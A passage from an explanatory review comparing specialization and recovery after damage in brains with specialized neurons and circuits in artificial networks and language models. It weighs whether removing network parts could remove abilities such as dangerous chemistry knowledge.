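5. Further along the sheet, the favored range shifts a little. The same spacing keeps winning over a long stretch until the next one in the series fits better, and the pattern jumps. The jump is the border between two modules.

Khona and colleagues call this *peak selection*. It predicts that the spacings in neighboring modules should have ratios such as 3/2, 4/3 and 5/4, whatever the size of the sheet. In one animal, the ratios were 1.514, 1.343 and 1.247. Put another way, the four spacings are close to a single length of about 195 centimeters divided by successive whole numbers.

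| Observed spacing (cm) | 195 cm divided by | Result (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 98.4 | 2 | 97.5 |
| 65.0 | 3 | 65.0 |
| 48.4 | 4 | 48.8 |
| 38.8 | 5 | 39.0 |

The match is impressive, although the researchers chose the formula's one adjustable number to fit the data. In their simulations, a longer sheet had larger modules but not more of them. MIT News' *How nature organizes itself, from brain cells to ecosystems* gives a further prediction that there may be no gene or cell property that changes abruptly where one module ends and another begins. Mechanisms other than peak selection are also possible. In *A geometric attractor mechanism for self-organization of entorhinal grid modules*, Kang and Balasubramanian (2019) had already obtained separate modules from a gradual change by adding excitation along the same axis.

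Grid modules all do the same job at different scales, so the model doesn't explain why one patch of cortex handles faces and another handles words. It does show that sharp borders don't prove each region has its own genetic instruction. The simulated modules also worked independently, although connections ran as smoothly across their borders as within them. It would therefore be hard to find the modules by looking for gaps in a complete wiring diagram of the sheet.

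### Is the cortex a general learning machine?

In a 2015 online essay, Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, drew a much broader conclusion from the evidence for learning, arguing that the brain is a "universal learning machine". In his view, evolution supplies the learning and reward machinery, a rough initial architecture and a small library of simple circuits, and everything else of significance in the mind is learned. He presented this as an alternative to Cosmides and Tooby's theory of evolved modules. His account has much in common with Byrnes's idea of a learning subsystem that starts out knowing very little.

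Cannell argues that the genome is too small to specify the brain's connections one by one, so he expects genes to specify large areas of cortex by repeating a simple pattern. A person's main visual area contains about 200 million neurons, but its size alone doesn't imply complicated innate instructions. He also cites experiments in which ferrets' auditory cortex received signals from the eyes and came to process vision. He adds that many different learning algorithms develop features like those of the cortex when they train on the same kind of sensory data.

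A reader of the essay objected that cortical regions have a consistent layout across people, and even across species. A general learner that started from nothing might process faces in different places in different people. Cannell replied that much of the pattern could be "just geography", with the visual cortex becoming visual because it is closest to the input from the eyes.

That explanation works well for areas that receive signals from the senses almost directly. For regions further along, such as the face area, geography has to include the visual map in newborn monkeys and the early connections of the word area. The same starting layout and similar habits of looking could produce the same arrangement in every member of a species, and similar ones in related species. The deprived monkeys, for example, developed scene patches in the normal places.

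But the more of this layout Cannell includes in his "rough initial architecture", the less his position differs from the view that learning builds on innate biases. The genome's limited capacity still leaves room for useful biases. A tendency to look at anything resembling two eyes and a mouth may take very little information to specify, and it would have large effects on what a baby learns. The evidence supports Cannell's claim that learning produces much of the cortex's specialization, but it is weaker support for the claim that all the significant mental algorithms are learned, because most of it comes from vision.

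### Who decides where the boundaries go?

The innate account corresponds to building a separate network for each subject and keeping the networks apart, much as Drexler first imagined. The developer knows what each network is for because they chose its subject before training.

If specialization comes from competition and experience, the boundaries inside a trained network will follow its training data and its objective, the score that training tries to improve. These boundaries may not match the ones a developer wants. For example, a developer might want a network to keep the chemistry of nerve agents separate from the chemistry of pesticides. The two have a lot in common, and if nothing in training makes it useful to process them separately, there is little reason to expect a boundary between them.

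A biased start gives developers some influence, for example by dividing a network into parts with few connections between them. But *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) found in small artificial networks that separate structures do not in general guarantee separate functions. Specialization also depends on the data. *When and why modular representations emerge* (Johnston and Fusi, 2026) trained networks on complex tasks and found that specialized groups of units formed only when the input varied in a small number of ways. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) worked out conditions on the data under which an efficient network represents each variable in separate units. Developers can also change the training objective. *Modular connectivity in neural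 networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (Qian, Liang and Fiete, 2025) added a training penalty that leads to modular connections.

A network may develop a part for a subject even if its training data leaves that subject out. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) removed every picture containing a face from the training set of AlexNet, an image-recognition network. Unlike the three monkeys, the network still developed face-selective units. These were less specific to faces than usual, but the network had no significant trouble telling faces apart.

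## What happens when a brain region is damaged or loses its input?

Brain regions form where they do partly because of the signals that reach them. If those signals stop, or an injury destroys the region, other tissue may do some of its work. Neuroscientists call the brain's ability to reorganize in response to experience, deprivation or injury *plasticity*, and they disagree about how far it goes. An ability removed by removing a part may therefore come back somewhere else.

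### Language after a stroke at birth

Adults who lose most of the left hemisphere's language areas, as S.A. and P.R. did, seldom regain full language, but babies can do much better. In *Language and developmental plasticity after perinatal stroke* (2022), Newport, Seydell-Greenwald and colleagues compared 15 people aged 9 to 26 who had had a left-hemisphere stroke around the time of birth with 12 of their healthy siblings. Each stroke had affected at least a third of the cortex supplied by the artery that feeds the language areas.

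In the scanner, participants heard sentences such as "A big gray animal is an elephant" and pressed a button if the sentence was correct. For comparison, they heard the same recordings backwards and pressed the button if a beep followed. All the siblings used mainly the left hemisphere to understand the sentences. Of the 15 people who had had strokes, 14 used mainly the right, in frontal and temporal regions that roughly mirror the usual ones. The other person had one of the two smallest strokes.

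The right hemisphere handled language well. Even on sentences with one clause embedded in the middle of another, the stroke group scored about the same as their siblings. The only significant difference on the language tests was on a very easy comprehension test, where the stroke group scored 98 percent and the siblings 99.7. The stroke group tended to have mild problems outside language, such as slower processing and a slightly smaller short-term memory.

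The language network also seems to move to the right hemisphere as a whole. Even when a stroke had spared the front or the back of the left-hemisphere language territory, language developed in both frontal and temporal regions on the right. Those regions normally help people recognize emotion in a voice, and they still did so. When participants judged whether a sentence sounded happy, sad or angry, the stroke group was right 91 percent of the time and the siblings 93 percent. Language and emotion recognition used partly separate areas of the right hemisphere.

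Newport and colleagues chose people born at full term with few other medical problems, so their results show what the right hemisphere can do in good conditions. Outcomes are often worse. Heimgärtner, Gschaidmeier and colleagues (2024) describe lasting language problems after childhood strokes in *The long-term negative impact of childhood stroke on language*.

In *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), the neuroscientists Tamar Makin and John Krakauer doubt that the right hemisphere takes on a new function. They point out that the same right-hemisphere regions are active, though less strongly, when healthy people understand sentences. Some healthy people process language mainly in the right hemisphere. Other researchers have found language problems in children after strokes in either hemisphere, which suggests that the right hemisphere normally contributes to language.

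Newport and colleagues accept much of this. They think early recovery is possible because young children use both hemispheres for sentences more evenly than adults do. The two camps therefore agree that language can develop only in certain places, and disagree mainly about whether to call the result reorganization. But an adult's right hemisphere usually can't support full language by itself, so a child's right hemisphere must learn a great deal even if it starts with some relevant ability.

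### Growing up with one hemisphere

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect an entire hemisphere in children with severe epilepsy, an operation called a hemispherectomy. Dorit Kliemann and colleagues (2019) scanned six adults who had had this operation as children. The remaining hemisphere still had the normal set of networks, and regions within each network were active together about as strongly as in people with two hemispheres. But activity in different networks was more closely linked than usual.

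Michael Granovetter and colleagues (2022) tested word and face recognition in people who had lost a hemisphere in childhood. Word recognition usually relies more on the left hemisphere, and face recognition more on the right. On average, the participants got more than 80 percent of the answers right on both kinds of task, whichever hemisphere they had kept. They still did significantly worse than people with two hemispheres, so one hemisphere can do both jobs, but not as well as two.

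Tina Liu and colleagues (2018) followed a boy known as U.D. for three years after surgeons removed his right occipital lobe and the back of his right temporal lobe, when he was almost seven. His intelligence and his recognition of faces and objects were normal for his age. In his left hemisphere, regions for scenes and objects were stable early on, while regions for faces and words emerged later and competed for space. But he remained blind to the left side of his view, and the researchers found no sign in the scans that other cortex had taken over that part of the visual map. U.D. seems to have recovered abilities that his remaining tissue was already suited to support, since the left hemisphere normally responds to faces to some extent, but its early visual areas receive hardly any signals from the left side of the view.

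### Sending a region the wrong signals

The experiments on rewired ferrets that Cannell cited went as follows:

1. In newborn ferrets, researchers redirected nerve fibers from the eye to the relay station that normally passes sounds to the auditory cortex.
2. When the ferrets grew up, patches of their auditory cortex responded to lines at particular angles, much as visual cortex does. The connections within the auditory cortex had also come to resemble those of visual cortex.
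3. In a later experiment, researchers rewired one side of the brain and trained the ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds. They then destroyed the normal visual pathway on that side, and the ferrets could still detect lights through the rewired one.
4. When the researchers also destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets largely stopped detecting those lights but still detected sounds.

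Makin and Krakauer call a change reorganization only if the region receives a new kind of input, carries out a new computation, and produces a result that guides behavior. The ferret experiment comes closer to meeting these conditions than any of their other examples, but the ferrets only had to notice a light, which doesn't require knowing the angle of a line. Makin and Krakauer therefore think that the auditory cortex may have used its general ability to detect signals on input from an unusual source. The original researchers also suggested that the primary sensory areas perform similar operations on whatever input they receive. Nobody knows whether the experiment would have worked if the signals had gone to the prefrontal cortex, which has a different structure.

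This is a good objection to the claim that any patch of cortex can learn anything. It is a weaker objection to the claim that input largely determines what a sensory area represents, because signals from the eye were enough to produce a map of line angles in a region that normally processes sound.

In people born blind, the visual cortex lacks its normal input. Marina Bedny and colleagues (2011) found that parts of their left visual cortex responded more to meaningful sentences than to harder tasks with less linguistic content, so effort alone is unlikely to explain the response. Bedny later concluded that human cortex is "cognitively pluripotent" at birth, meaning that a region can take on a wide range of unrelated functions.

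Magnetic stimulation provides some evidence that blind people use the activity in their visual cortex. In one experiment, pulses over the visual cortex doubled the number of errors they made when reading Braille. These pulses disrupted reading more than pulses over the hand's touch area did, which should not happen if the visual cortex had simply become extra cortex for touch. A later experiment found that such pulses also interfere with finding suitable words, so the pulses in the first experiment may have disrupted language rather than touch. Makin and Krakauer also warn that the effects of repeated pulses spread to other regions.

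They favor the explanation that a region keeps its function but receives information about the same subject from another sense. For example, a region of visual cortex that responds to pictures of bodies in sighted people responds in blind people when they feel models of hands. Some of these effects also occur in sighted people. Patterns of activity in their visual cortex carry some information about which category of object a sound belongs to, and after Braille training, their visual word form area becomes active when they read with their fingers.

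In deaf cats, a brain region can keep its function but use a new kind of input. In hearing cats, cooling one auditory area makes it hard to locate sounds on the opposite side but doesn't affect locating things by sight. In three cats that had been deaf since soon after birth, cooling the same area almost eliminated their ability to locate things by sight on that side. The area seems to work out where things are, using sound in hearing cats and sight in deaf cats. Cooling the primary auditory cortex didn't affect the deaf cats' vision, so the change seems to be limited to areas that handle more abstract information.

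Another argument that the visual cortex doesn't switch to another job when it loses input comes from children who were blind or nearly blind from birth and whose cataracts surgeons removed as late as age 12. These children could see something immediately and were even fooled by a visual illusion that depends on perspective. If their visual cortex had given up vision for another job, they should have needed a long time to get it back. However, some light may have reached their eyes before the operation, which might have preserved the normal circuits.

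This explanation works better for bodies and locations than for language, because it is hard to say that a visual region is doing its usual job when it processes sentences in someone born blind. Makin and Krakauer reply that the experiments on such complex tasks have too many alternative explanations to show that the primary visual cortex has a new function. Their reply leaves open whether higher visual regions can acquire one.

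### Regaining language as an adult

About a third of people who have a stroke have aphasia at first, and roughly half of them recover much or all of their language. *Task-induced brain activity in aphasic stroke patients* reports that the initial severity of the aphasia and the size of the damage explain only about a third of the differences in recovery. After a stroke, adults sometimes use the right-hemisphere counterparts of the language areas more, but Newport and colleagues describe these changes as very modest and unable to make up fully for the loss of the left-hemisphere network.

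The multiple-demand network might also help patients recover. *Task-induced brain activity in aphasic stroke patients* argues that recovery may depend as much on domain-general networks as on the language network. Domain-general regions could take over some of the processing of words and grammar, or they could provide attention and control as usual while the damaged language network continues to process language. Higher activity in these regions after a stroke is consistent with both, because even an ordinary sentence is difficult for someone with aphasia and so would require more attention and control.

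Sonia Brownsett and colleagues (2014) compared 16 people who had long-term aphasia with healthy people as both groups listened to sentences they had to repeat. When the researchers distorted the speech, a region near the midline of the frontal lobes became more active in the healthy group. The same region was active in the patients when they heard clear speech, and patients with more activity there tended to communicate better.

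Healthy people recruit the same domain-general region as stroke patients whenever speech is hard to follow, which favors the view that such regions work harder after a stroke at the job they already have. This doesn't prove that the extra effort improves recovery, because patients with better attention might both activate the region more and communicate better. To show that a domain-general region had taken over language, researchers would need evidence that it had begun to process words or grammar in a way it did not before the stroke.

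Hand movements provide clearer evidence of how adults recover. Makin and Krakauer describe two monkeys that regained much of the use of a hand within about four months of losing the entire hand area of the primary motor cortex. At nine months, researchers temporarily inactivated what remained of the motor cortex, and the monkeys could still use the hand. Damaging nearby premotor regions brought the impairment back. Those regions had helped control the hand before the injury, so the monkeys recovered by relying more on them.

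### Do body maps change after an amputation?

The best-known evidence for reorganization in adults comes from the primary somatosensory cortex, a strip of cortex that maps touch on the body. When monkeys lose a finger, cells in that finger's part of the map come to respond to the neighboring fingers instead. When they lose all feeling in an arm, the hand's part of the map comes to respond to the face. Many neuroscientists concluded that active body parts take over unused cortex.

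One problem with these maps is that researchers usually assign each point to the body part that activates it most, even if several parts activate it. In one experiment, researchers numbed people's index fingers with an injection and found that the finger's territory now seemed to belong to the thumb and middle finger. But the same apparent takeover showed up when they redrew the map from scans taken before the injection and left the index finger out of the comparison. The neighboring fingers had always activated that territory a little, so the map assigned it to them once the index finger was excluded.

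The monkeys' hand area seems to respond to the face because its usual input route now also carries some information from the face. The response disappeared when researchers inactivated the part of the brainstem that relays signals from the hand, and remained when they inactivated the face area of the cortex, so it may not come from new connections in the cortex. The way researchers drew the map does not fully explain the response either.

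In *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025) followed three adults who were about to lose an arm to find out whether amputation changes the map. They scanned each person twice before the operation and again three and six months afterwards, and scanned two of them once more after 1.5 or five years. Before the operation, participants moved their fingers. Afterwards they tried to move the missing ones, which people with a phantom limb can feel themselves doing. Sixteen people with both arms served as controls.

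The activity pattern for each finger was similar before the amputation and six months after it, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.91. A computer program trained on the earlier scans could also tell the phantom fingers apart in the latest scans, with accuracies of 90, 67 and 89 percent, all above chance. The area for the lips did not spread into the area for the hand. In some comparisons the fingers seemed slightly less distinct, but the evidence for this was weak. The activity also looked much like that of 26 people who had lost an arm an average of 23.5 years earlier. *Revealing the neural fingerprints of a missing hand* (Kikkert, Kolasinski and colleagues, 2016) had already found detailed finger maps decades after amputation, but it had no scans from before the operation to show whether those maps had changed.

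The study included only three people, but each served as their own comparison, and a large takeover would probably have been noticed in at least one of them. The scans mainly show that the old map survives. Schone and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers think preservation and reorganization can coexist, and that others have observed remapping in children after amputation.

Some evidence from adults also suggests that the cortex can reorganize. *Cortical Plasticity After Surgical Tendon Transfer in Tetraplegics* describes paralyzed patients who gained a hand grip when surgeons attached the tendon of an elbow muscle to the hand. Over the following months, the muscle's representation in the cortex moved towards the hand area. The researchers called this only a first indication because they had few patients. The surgery is also a different kind of change from an amputation, because these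 patients learned a new use for a muscle instead of only losing a body part.

Clinicians also have reasons to believe in reorganization. *Beyond motor recovery*, a review of facial paralysis, cites a finding that patients with worse involuntary facial movements have greater changes in the motor cortex. It concludes that these changes are more than a side effect, but worse nerve damage could cause both. Researchers have also linked phantom limb pain to a takeover of the missing limb's territory in the brain, and in a small group of patients the pain decreased as the brain's map of the body returned to normal. But according to *The Stochastic Entanglement and Phantom Motor Execution Hypotheses*, a systematic review judged the evidence for this link to be limited.

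Makin and Krakauer conclude that reorganization as a distinct form of plasticity does not exist, and that each region's function is probably largely fixed at birth. The evidence supports the first claim well for adults' primary sensory and motor areas, but the second claim goes further than their evidence. The monkeys raised without seeing faces never developed normal face patches, and the visual word form area depends on learning to read. Cortex may start with limited possibilities and still need experience to settle on one of them. The theory also risks becoming impossible to refute, because whatever a region learns to do, somebody can say that it must have had a latent capacity for it.

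### What could carry over to a retrained network?

A brain can keep or regain a function after losing the region that usually supports it. People can understand complex sentences after losing the usual language areas at birth, and monkeys can use a hand after losing the motor cortex that normally controls it. The same is probably true of artificial networks. If a developer removes the units that an ability depends on and then retrains the network on tasks where the ability is useful, the network may rebuild it from whatever related knowledge remains.

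It is hard to predict how often this would happen, because an artificial network could recover either less or more than a person would. A brain has two similar hemispheres, so the right one is an unusually good substitute for the left. Most artificial networks have no such built-in substitute, although they may hold several partial versions of the same ability. But retraining can adjust every connection in an artificial network, while adult cortex seems to rely mostly on strengthening connections it already has.

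Compensation is also strongest while the system is still learning. How far this applies to an artificial network depends on why children recover better than adults. If Newport and colleagues are right that the right hemisphere can take on language because language has not yet settled on the left, a network might compensate in a similar way early in training, before its parts have specialized. But if adults recover less because their cells have become less able to change, the pattern may not carry over to networks, because a developer can resume training a finished model at any time and choose how quickly its connections change.

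People also keep pursuing their goals with the brain function that remains. Blind people who want to read or find their way can learn to do so by touch and sound, sometimes by listening for echoes from walls and other obstacles. Practice seems to explain much of their skill at touch, since sighted people can catch up by training on the same tests. People with aphasia still try to communicate. But these studies measured abilities rather than goals, and frontal damage can disrupt the pursuit of goals while leaving many abilities intact, as it did in Shallice and Burgess's patients.

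This lesson is the least certain to apply to an artificial network, which may not have stable goals. If Byrnes is right, a person's goals may survive these injuries because the damage mostly spares the steering subsystem below the cortex. Nobody knows in advance whether a network trained end to end has anything comparable outside the part a developer removes. Retraining might also change the network's goals, since it adjusts the remaining parts to do well on whatever the developer rewards.

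## Do artificial neural networks develop specialized parts?

A developer can remove an ability from a network by deleting a part only if the ability depends mainly on that part. Nobody assigns different jobs to the parts of an ordinary neural network, so any specialization has to emerge from training. Researchers have found specialized parts in small networks and, more recently, in language models, where they have borrowed methods and categories from neuroscience.

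### Divisions of labor in small networks

In 2019 Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained recurrent networks, whose units feed their activity back to one another over time, on many simple laboratory tasks, such as responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus or reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. They measured each unit's specialization by comparing how much its activity varied during two tasks. A unit with a variance of 9 in one task and 1 in the other scores (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8, which makes it fairly specialized, while a unit that varies equally in both scores 0. In some networks most units were specialized, and disabling a group of similar units mainly harmed performance on that group's tasks. In others, most units took part in both tasks. The activation function, the formula that turns a unit's input into its output, determined which pattern developed.

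Róbert Csordás and colleagues (2020) examined connections instead of units. They kept a trained network's weights fixed and, for one function at a time, learned a mask that specifies which connections to keep and which to set to zero. If the masks for two functions keep the same connections, the functions share a part. They found that ordinary networks often don't reuse a part when the same operation is needed in a different setting. This makes an operation harder to remove, because the network may implement it in more than one place.

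In 2022 Katharina Dobs and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on both faces and objects. The networks split into two subnetworks, one for faces and one for objects, a division closer to the brain's.

These networks had several clearly different tasks to learn, whereas a language model starts with one, predicting the next piece of text. There is no obvious reason for it to divide that task into the same subjects as the cortex.

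### How to find the neurons a task depends on

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looked for this division in six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. None of the six is a mixture of experts, so nobody had built divisions into them. The researchers used 46 tasks in four domains, and each domain corresponds to a network in the human brain. Eight tasks covered language, 20 formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine physical reasoning and nine social reasoning.

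Each task consists of pairs of problems that differ in one detail, which changes the right answer. A model should continue "The keys on the table" with "are", but "The key on the table" with "is". In a social task, Wei feels proud if Ali lauded him in front of the class and ashamed if Ali shamed him. Han and colleagues used only the pairs in which a model got both versions right. They then estimated how much each neuron contributed to the right answer, using a method called attribution patching:

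1. Run the model on the original problem and record the activity of every neuron in its feed-forward layers. These layers process the text one position at a time, while the attention layers between them move information from one position to another.
2. Run the model on the alternative problem and record the same neurons again.
3. Calculate how much the model's preference for the right answer would change if a neuron's activity changed slightly. This quantity is the gradient.
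4. Multiply the difference in the neuron's activity by its gradient, and add up the results over all the pairs in the task.

For neuron *i*, the score on one pair is

score<sub>*i*</sub> = (*z*<sub>*i*</sub> on the original − *z*<sub>*i*</sub> on the alternative) × gradient<sub>*i*</sub>

where *z*<sub>*i*</sub> is the neuron's activity. Suppose one neuron has an activity of 3 after "keys" and 1 after "key", and its gradient is 0.2. Its score is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. A second neuron responds to the difference much more strongly, with activities of 6 and 1, but its gradient is only 0.01, so its score is 0.05. The second neuron registers whether the subject is plural but hardly affects the choice of verb.

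A brain scan can show only the first factor, the difference in activity. Attribution patching also estimates whether the output depends on that difference. The estimate is approximate because the method assumes the effect of a change is proportional to its size. But it is much faster than testing each neuron separately, and even the smallest of the six models has about 1.3 million of these neurons.

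### How many neurons do two tasks share?

For each task, Han and colleagues listed the 0.1 percent of neurons with the highest scores, which came to 1,311 neurons in the smallest model and 2,523 in the largest. They measured the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. For example, two lists of ten neurons with three in common contain 17 different neurons, so their overlap is 3/17, or about 18 percent. The researchers rescaled the percentages in one diagram to make it easier to read, but they based all their statistics on the raw figures.

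On average, two tasks from the same domain overlapped by 12.9 percent and two tasks from different domains by 3.0 percent. For lists of 1,311 neurons, that is about 300 shared neurons within a domain and about 76 across domains. Two lists of that size drawn at random from 1.3 million neurons would share one or two, so even tasks from different domains share dozens of times more neurons than expected by chance.

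The researchers also had an algorithm sort the 46 tasks into four groups using only the overlaps. These groups matched the four domains well, scoring 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the match expected by chance. The pattern was similar in all six models.

The important neurons for the four domains are mostly intermixed in the same middle and late layers. Only the language neurons also appear in substantial numbers in the early layers, which would make sense if the model works out a sentence's grammar before reasoning about its content. Unlike the cortex, these models have no separate region for social reasoning.

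### What happened when researchers interfered with the neurons

To test whether the neurons on the lists matter, Han and colleagues took the list for one task and, while the model did a different task, replaced each listed neuron's activity with the value it would have had on an alternative version of the problem. For example, they could replace the activity of the neurons for adding two numbers while the model solved 19*u* + 14 = 413, where the answer is 21. In the alternative version, the total is 337 and the answer is 17. If the model uses the addition neurons to solve equations, the swap should push its answer towards 17.

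They did this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of different tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not. The results varied a good deal between domains:

| Domain | Overlap with tasks in the same domain | Overlap with tasks in other domains | Accuracy lost on tasks in the same domain | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains |
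|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Formal reasoning has the most tasks, so it supplies 380 of the 580 pairs within a domain and dominates the average of 25.9 points. If each domain counted equally, the average would be about 19 points. Language comes closest to a separate module. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between 7.9 and 2.0 points was not statistically significant. With only nine social tasks, the experiment may have been too small to detect a real effect.

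The size of these losses also depends on how the neurons are disrupted. Swapping in values from the alternative problem gives the model misleading information, which is worse than giving it none. In one 32-billion-parameter model, the researchers also tried setting the same neurons to zero or to their average value. The loss within the language domain was 19.6 points with swapped values, 8.5 with zeros and 6.2 with averages. For physical reasoning, the losses were 14.9, 3.7 and 1.8 points. Even the smaller losses were concentrated in the matching domain, so the neurons are specialized. But the model keeps most of an ability without them, so the rest of the network must contribute much of that ability or be able to compensate for their absence.

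Han and colleagues had to silence many more neurons to see an effect in ordinary writing. They set 5 percent of a model's neurons to zero and asked it how a rubber band left in a hot car for days would differ from one kept at room temperature. With its language neurons silenced, the model correctly said that the heated band would pull back more weakly, but it made grammatical mistakes. With its physical-reasoning neurons silenced instead, it wrote good English but got the physics wrong. This looks like the double dissociations that neuropsychologists find in patients, though it is only one example from one model.

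### Is the pattern really about the subjects?

Tasks in the same domain also tend to use similar words. Physical tasks mention charcoal and bathtubs, and social tasks mention feelings, so the overlaps might reflect vocabulary instead of reasoning. To check this, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on the smallest version (124 million parameters) of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. The model got both versions of a problem right 77 percent of the time on the language tasks, but at most 9 percent of the time on the reasoning tasks. Guessing would give 25 percent, but the model did worse because it usually preferred the same answer to both versions.

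GPT-2 can represent the meanings of words about objects and feelings, so if vocabulary explained the pattern, GPT-2 should have shown the same four domains. It separated language from the other domains but separated the three kinds of reasoning only slightly from one another. This result is good evidence that the tasks alone don't create the pattern. It doesn't show that the ability to reason creates it, because GPT-2 also differs from the larger models in size and training, and no method can find the neurons behind an ability that a model lacks.

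As a second check, the researchers had the algorithm group the tasks by how similar their prompts were in meaning. These groups matched the four domains with a score of only 0.39, compared with 0.78 for groups based on shared neurons. Tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons after the researchers controlled for this similarity, but the effect was only about a third as large as when they controlled for simpler measures, such as shared vocabulary. Similar prompts may therefore explain much of the overlap, but not all of it.

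Some of the tasks are also so similar that shared neurons are to be expected. Eight of the nine arithmetic tasks combine two or three numbers by adding and subtracting or by multiplying and dividing, written in digits or in words. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same prompt with different scenes. The stronger evidence comes from tasks that look less alike, such as arithmetic and Python code, which share more neurons with each other than either does with physical reasoning.

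The analysis also covers only the most important 0.1 percent of neurons. When Han and colleagues lengthened the lists to 5 percent, the overlap was 14.1 percent within domains and 10.2 percent across them, so the fourfold difference shrank to about 1.4-fold. Longer lists overlap more by chance, but interfering with the neurons on them also did more damage in other domains. In the 32-billion-parameter model, tasks in other domains lost 16.6 points, up from 2.0 with the shorter lists, while tasks in the same domain lost 43.0. The models seem to have a small number of highly specialized neurons and many more that contribute a little to several domains. The researchers also didn't examine the attention layers, where specialization might look different.

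The four parts resemble brain networks less closely than their labels suggest. Han and colleagues chose the domains from neuroscience in advance, and they acknowledge that nobody has tested many of the tasks in a brain scanner. They matched formal reasoning with the multiple-demand network, which becomes active when people do arithmetic or read code but also responds to hard tasks on any subject. A counterpart in a language model would be a set of neurons that matter for hard tasks in every domain, but the set Han and colleagues found matters mainly for formal tasks. Their evidence supports domain-specific parts in language models but leaves open whether the models also have something like the brain's domain-general network.

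### Why other researchers found less separation

Earlier studies of language models had more mixed results. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the language localizer from brain research to 18 models. Disabling the units it selected harmed the models' language more than disabling the same number of other units did. The approach worked less well for reasoning, where disabling the units selected by the multiple-demand localizer lowered mathematics scores in some models but not in others. Results for theory of mind also varied by model.

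Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, doubt even the positive result for language. A few neurons in a language model are up to 20 times more active than others in the same layer. A method that looks for big differences in activity is likely to select these neurons whatever they do, and setting them to zero would then wreck the model's performance in general. A comparison with randomly chosen units doesn't remove this worry, since a random choice would rarely include the outliers.

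Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits instead. A circuit is a small set of connections between a model's components that is enough to do a task when the rest of the network receives misleading input. They measured how much of the model's performance a circuit preserves with the formula

*F* = (*m*<sub>C</sub> − *m*<sub>0</sub>) / (*m* − *m*<sub>0</sub>)

Here *m* is the whole model's score, *m*<sub>0</sub> is its score when every part receives misleading input, and *m*<sub>C</sub> is its score when only the circuit receives the right input. If these scores are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8, then *F* is 0.7/0.8, or about 88 percent. For each task, the researchers chose the smallest circuit they could find with an *F* of at least 85 percent.

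The study identified a circuit for each of ten tasks in five models with two to eight billion parameters. Five tasks were about the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five were about its use, such as naming the capital of France. If a model had a single language network, the circuits for form should overlap heavily with one another and hardly at all with the circuits for use. But the median overlap was 15 percent between two form tasks, 11 percent between two use tasks, and 11 percent between a form task and a use task.

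Hanna and colleagues' figure for language is close to the 9.9 percent that Han and colleagues found. However, the overlap between language and everything else was 11 percent for Hanna and colleagues and 1 percent for Han and colleagues. One likely reason is that Hanna and colleagues treated each feed-forward layer as a single component, although it contains tens of thousands of neurons. Two tasks that use different neurons in the same layer would then appear to share a part, as neighboring patches of cortex do in averaged brain scans. The newer study also used much larger models and split reasoning into several domains instead of treating it as one.

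Hanna and colleagues did find some separation when they tested what the circuits could do. A circuit for one task about form did better on other tasks about form than on tasks about use, and vice versa. So two circuits can share few connections and still do some of the same work.

### How functions can be separate when no neuron is

All of these methods treat a neuron or a connection as the smallest part that can specialize. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that such methods miss much of a network's organization. Suppose one neuron's activity is *a* + *b* and another's is *a* − *b*, where one task uses *a* and another uses *b*. If *a* is 3 and *b* is 1, the activities are 4 and 2. Silencing either neuron damages both tasks, so neither neuron is specialized. But the sum of the activities depends only on *a*, and their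 difference depends only on *b*. Changing the activities to 1 and −1 makes the sum zero and keeps the difference at 2, which removes *a* and leaves *b* intact.

On a graph with one neuron on each axis, *a* and *b* lie along two diagonal lines at right angles to each other. Each line is a subspace, which in a larger network can have many dimensions. Saha and colleagues distinguish three levels of modularity by how much one has to transform the neurons' activity to separate two functions:

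- *Unit-level modularity* requires each function to have its own neurons. Sorting the neurons into groups is enough to separate the functions.
- *Orthogonal modularity* requires each function to have its own subspace after a rotation, as in the example. Rotating the axes of the graph by 45 degrees would line them up with *a* and *b*.
- *Linear modularity* also allows stretching and slanting, within limits. If the two activities were *a* + *b* and *a* + 2*b*, the lines for *a* and *b* would not be at right angles, and no rotation could line up with both. Subtracting the first activity from the second would still give *b*, and subtracting the second from twice the first would give *a*.

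A network that is modular at one level is also modular at the levels below it in this list. To measure the separation, the researchers removed each function's part in turn and measured the loss of accuracy on each task. Their index is the smaller intended loss minus the larger unintended loss, with a minimum of zero. For example, they trained small recurrent networks to judge either the motion or the color of a stimulus. Removing the motion subspace lowered accuracy on motion by 36.4 points, from 87.2 to 50.8 percent, and accuracy on color by 3.6 points. Removing the color subspace lowered accuracy on color by 31.4 points and on motion by 2.6. The index is therefore 31.4 − 3.6 = 27.8 points, or about 0.28.

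They then returned to Yang's experiment. They trained networks of 256 units on 11 tasks, using two activation functions, and tried to separate the two tasks described earlier, responding in the opposite direction and choosing the stronger stimulus:

| How the researchers separated the tasks | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotated subspaces | 0.73 | 0.37 |
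| Linear subspaces | 0.70 | 0.47 |

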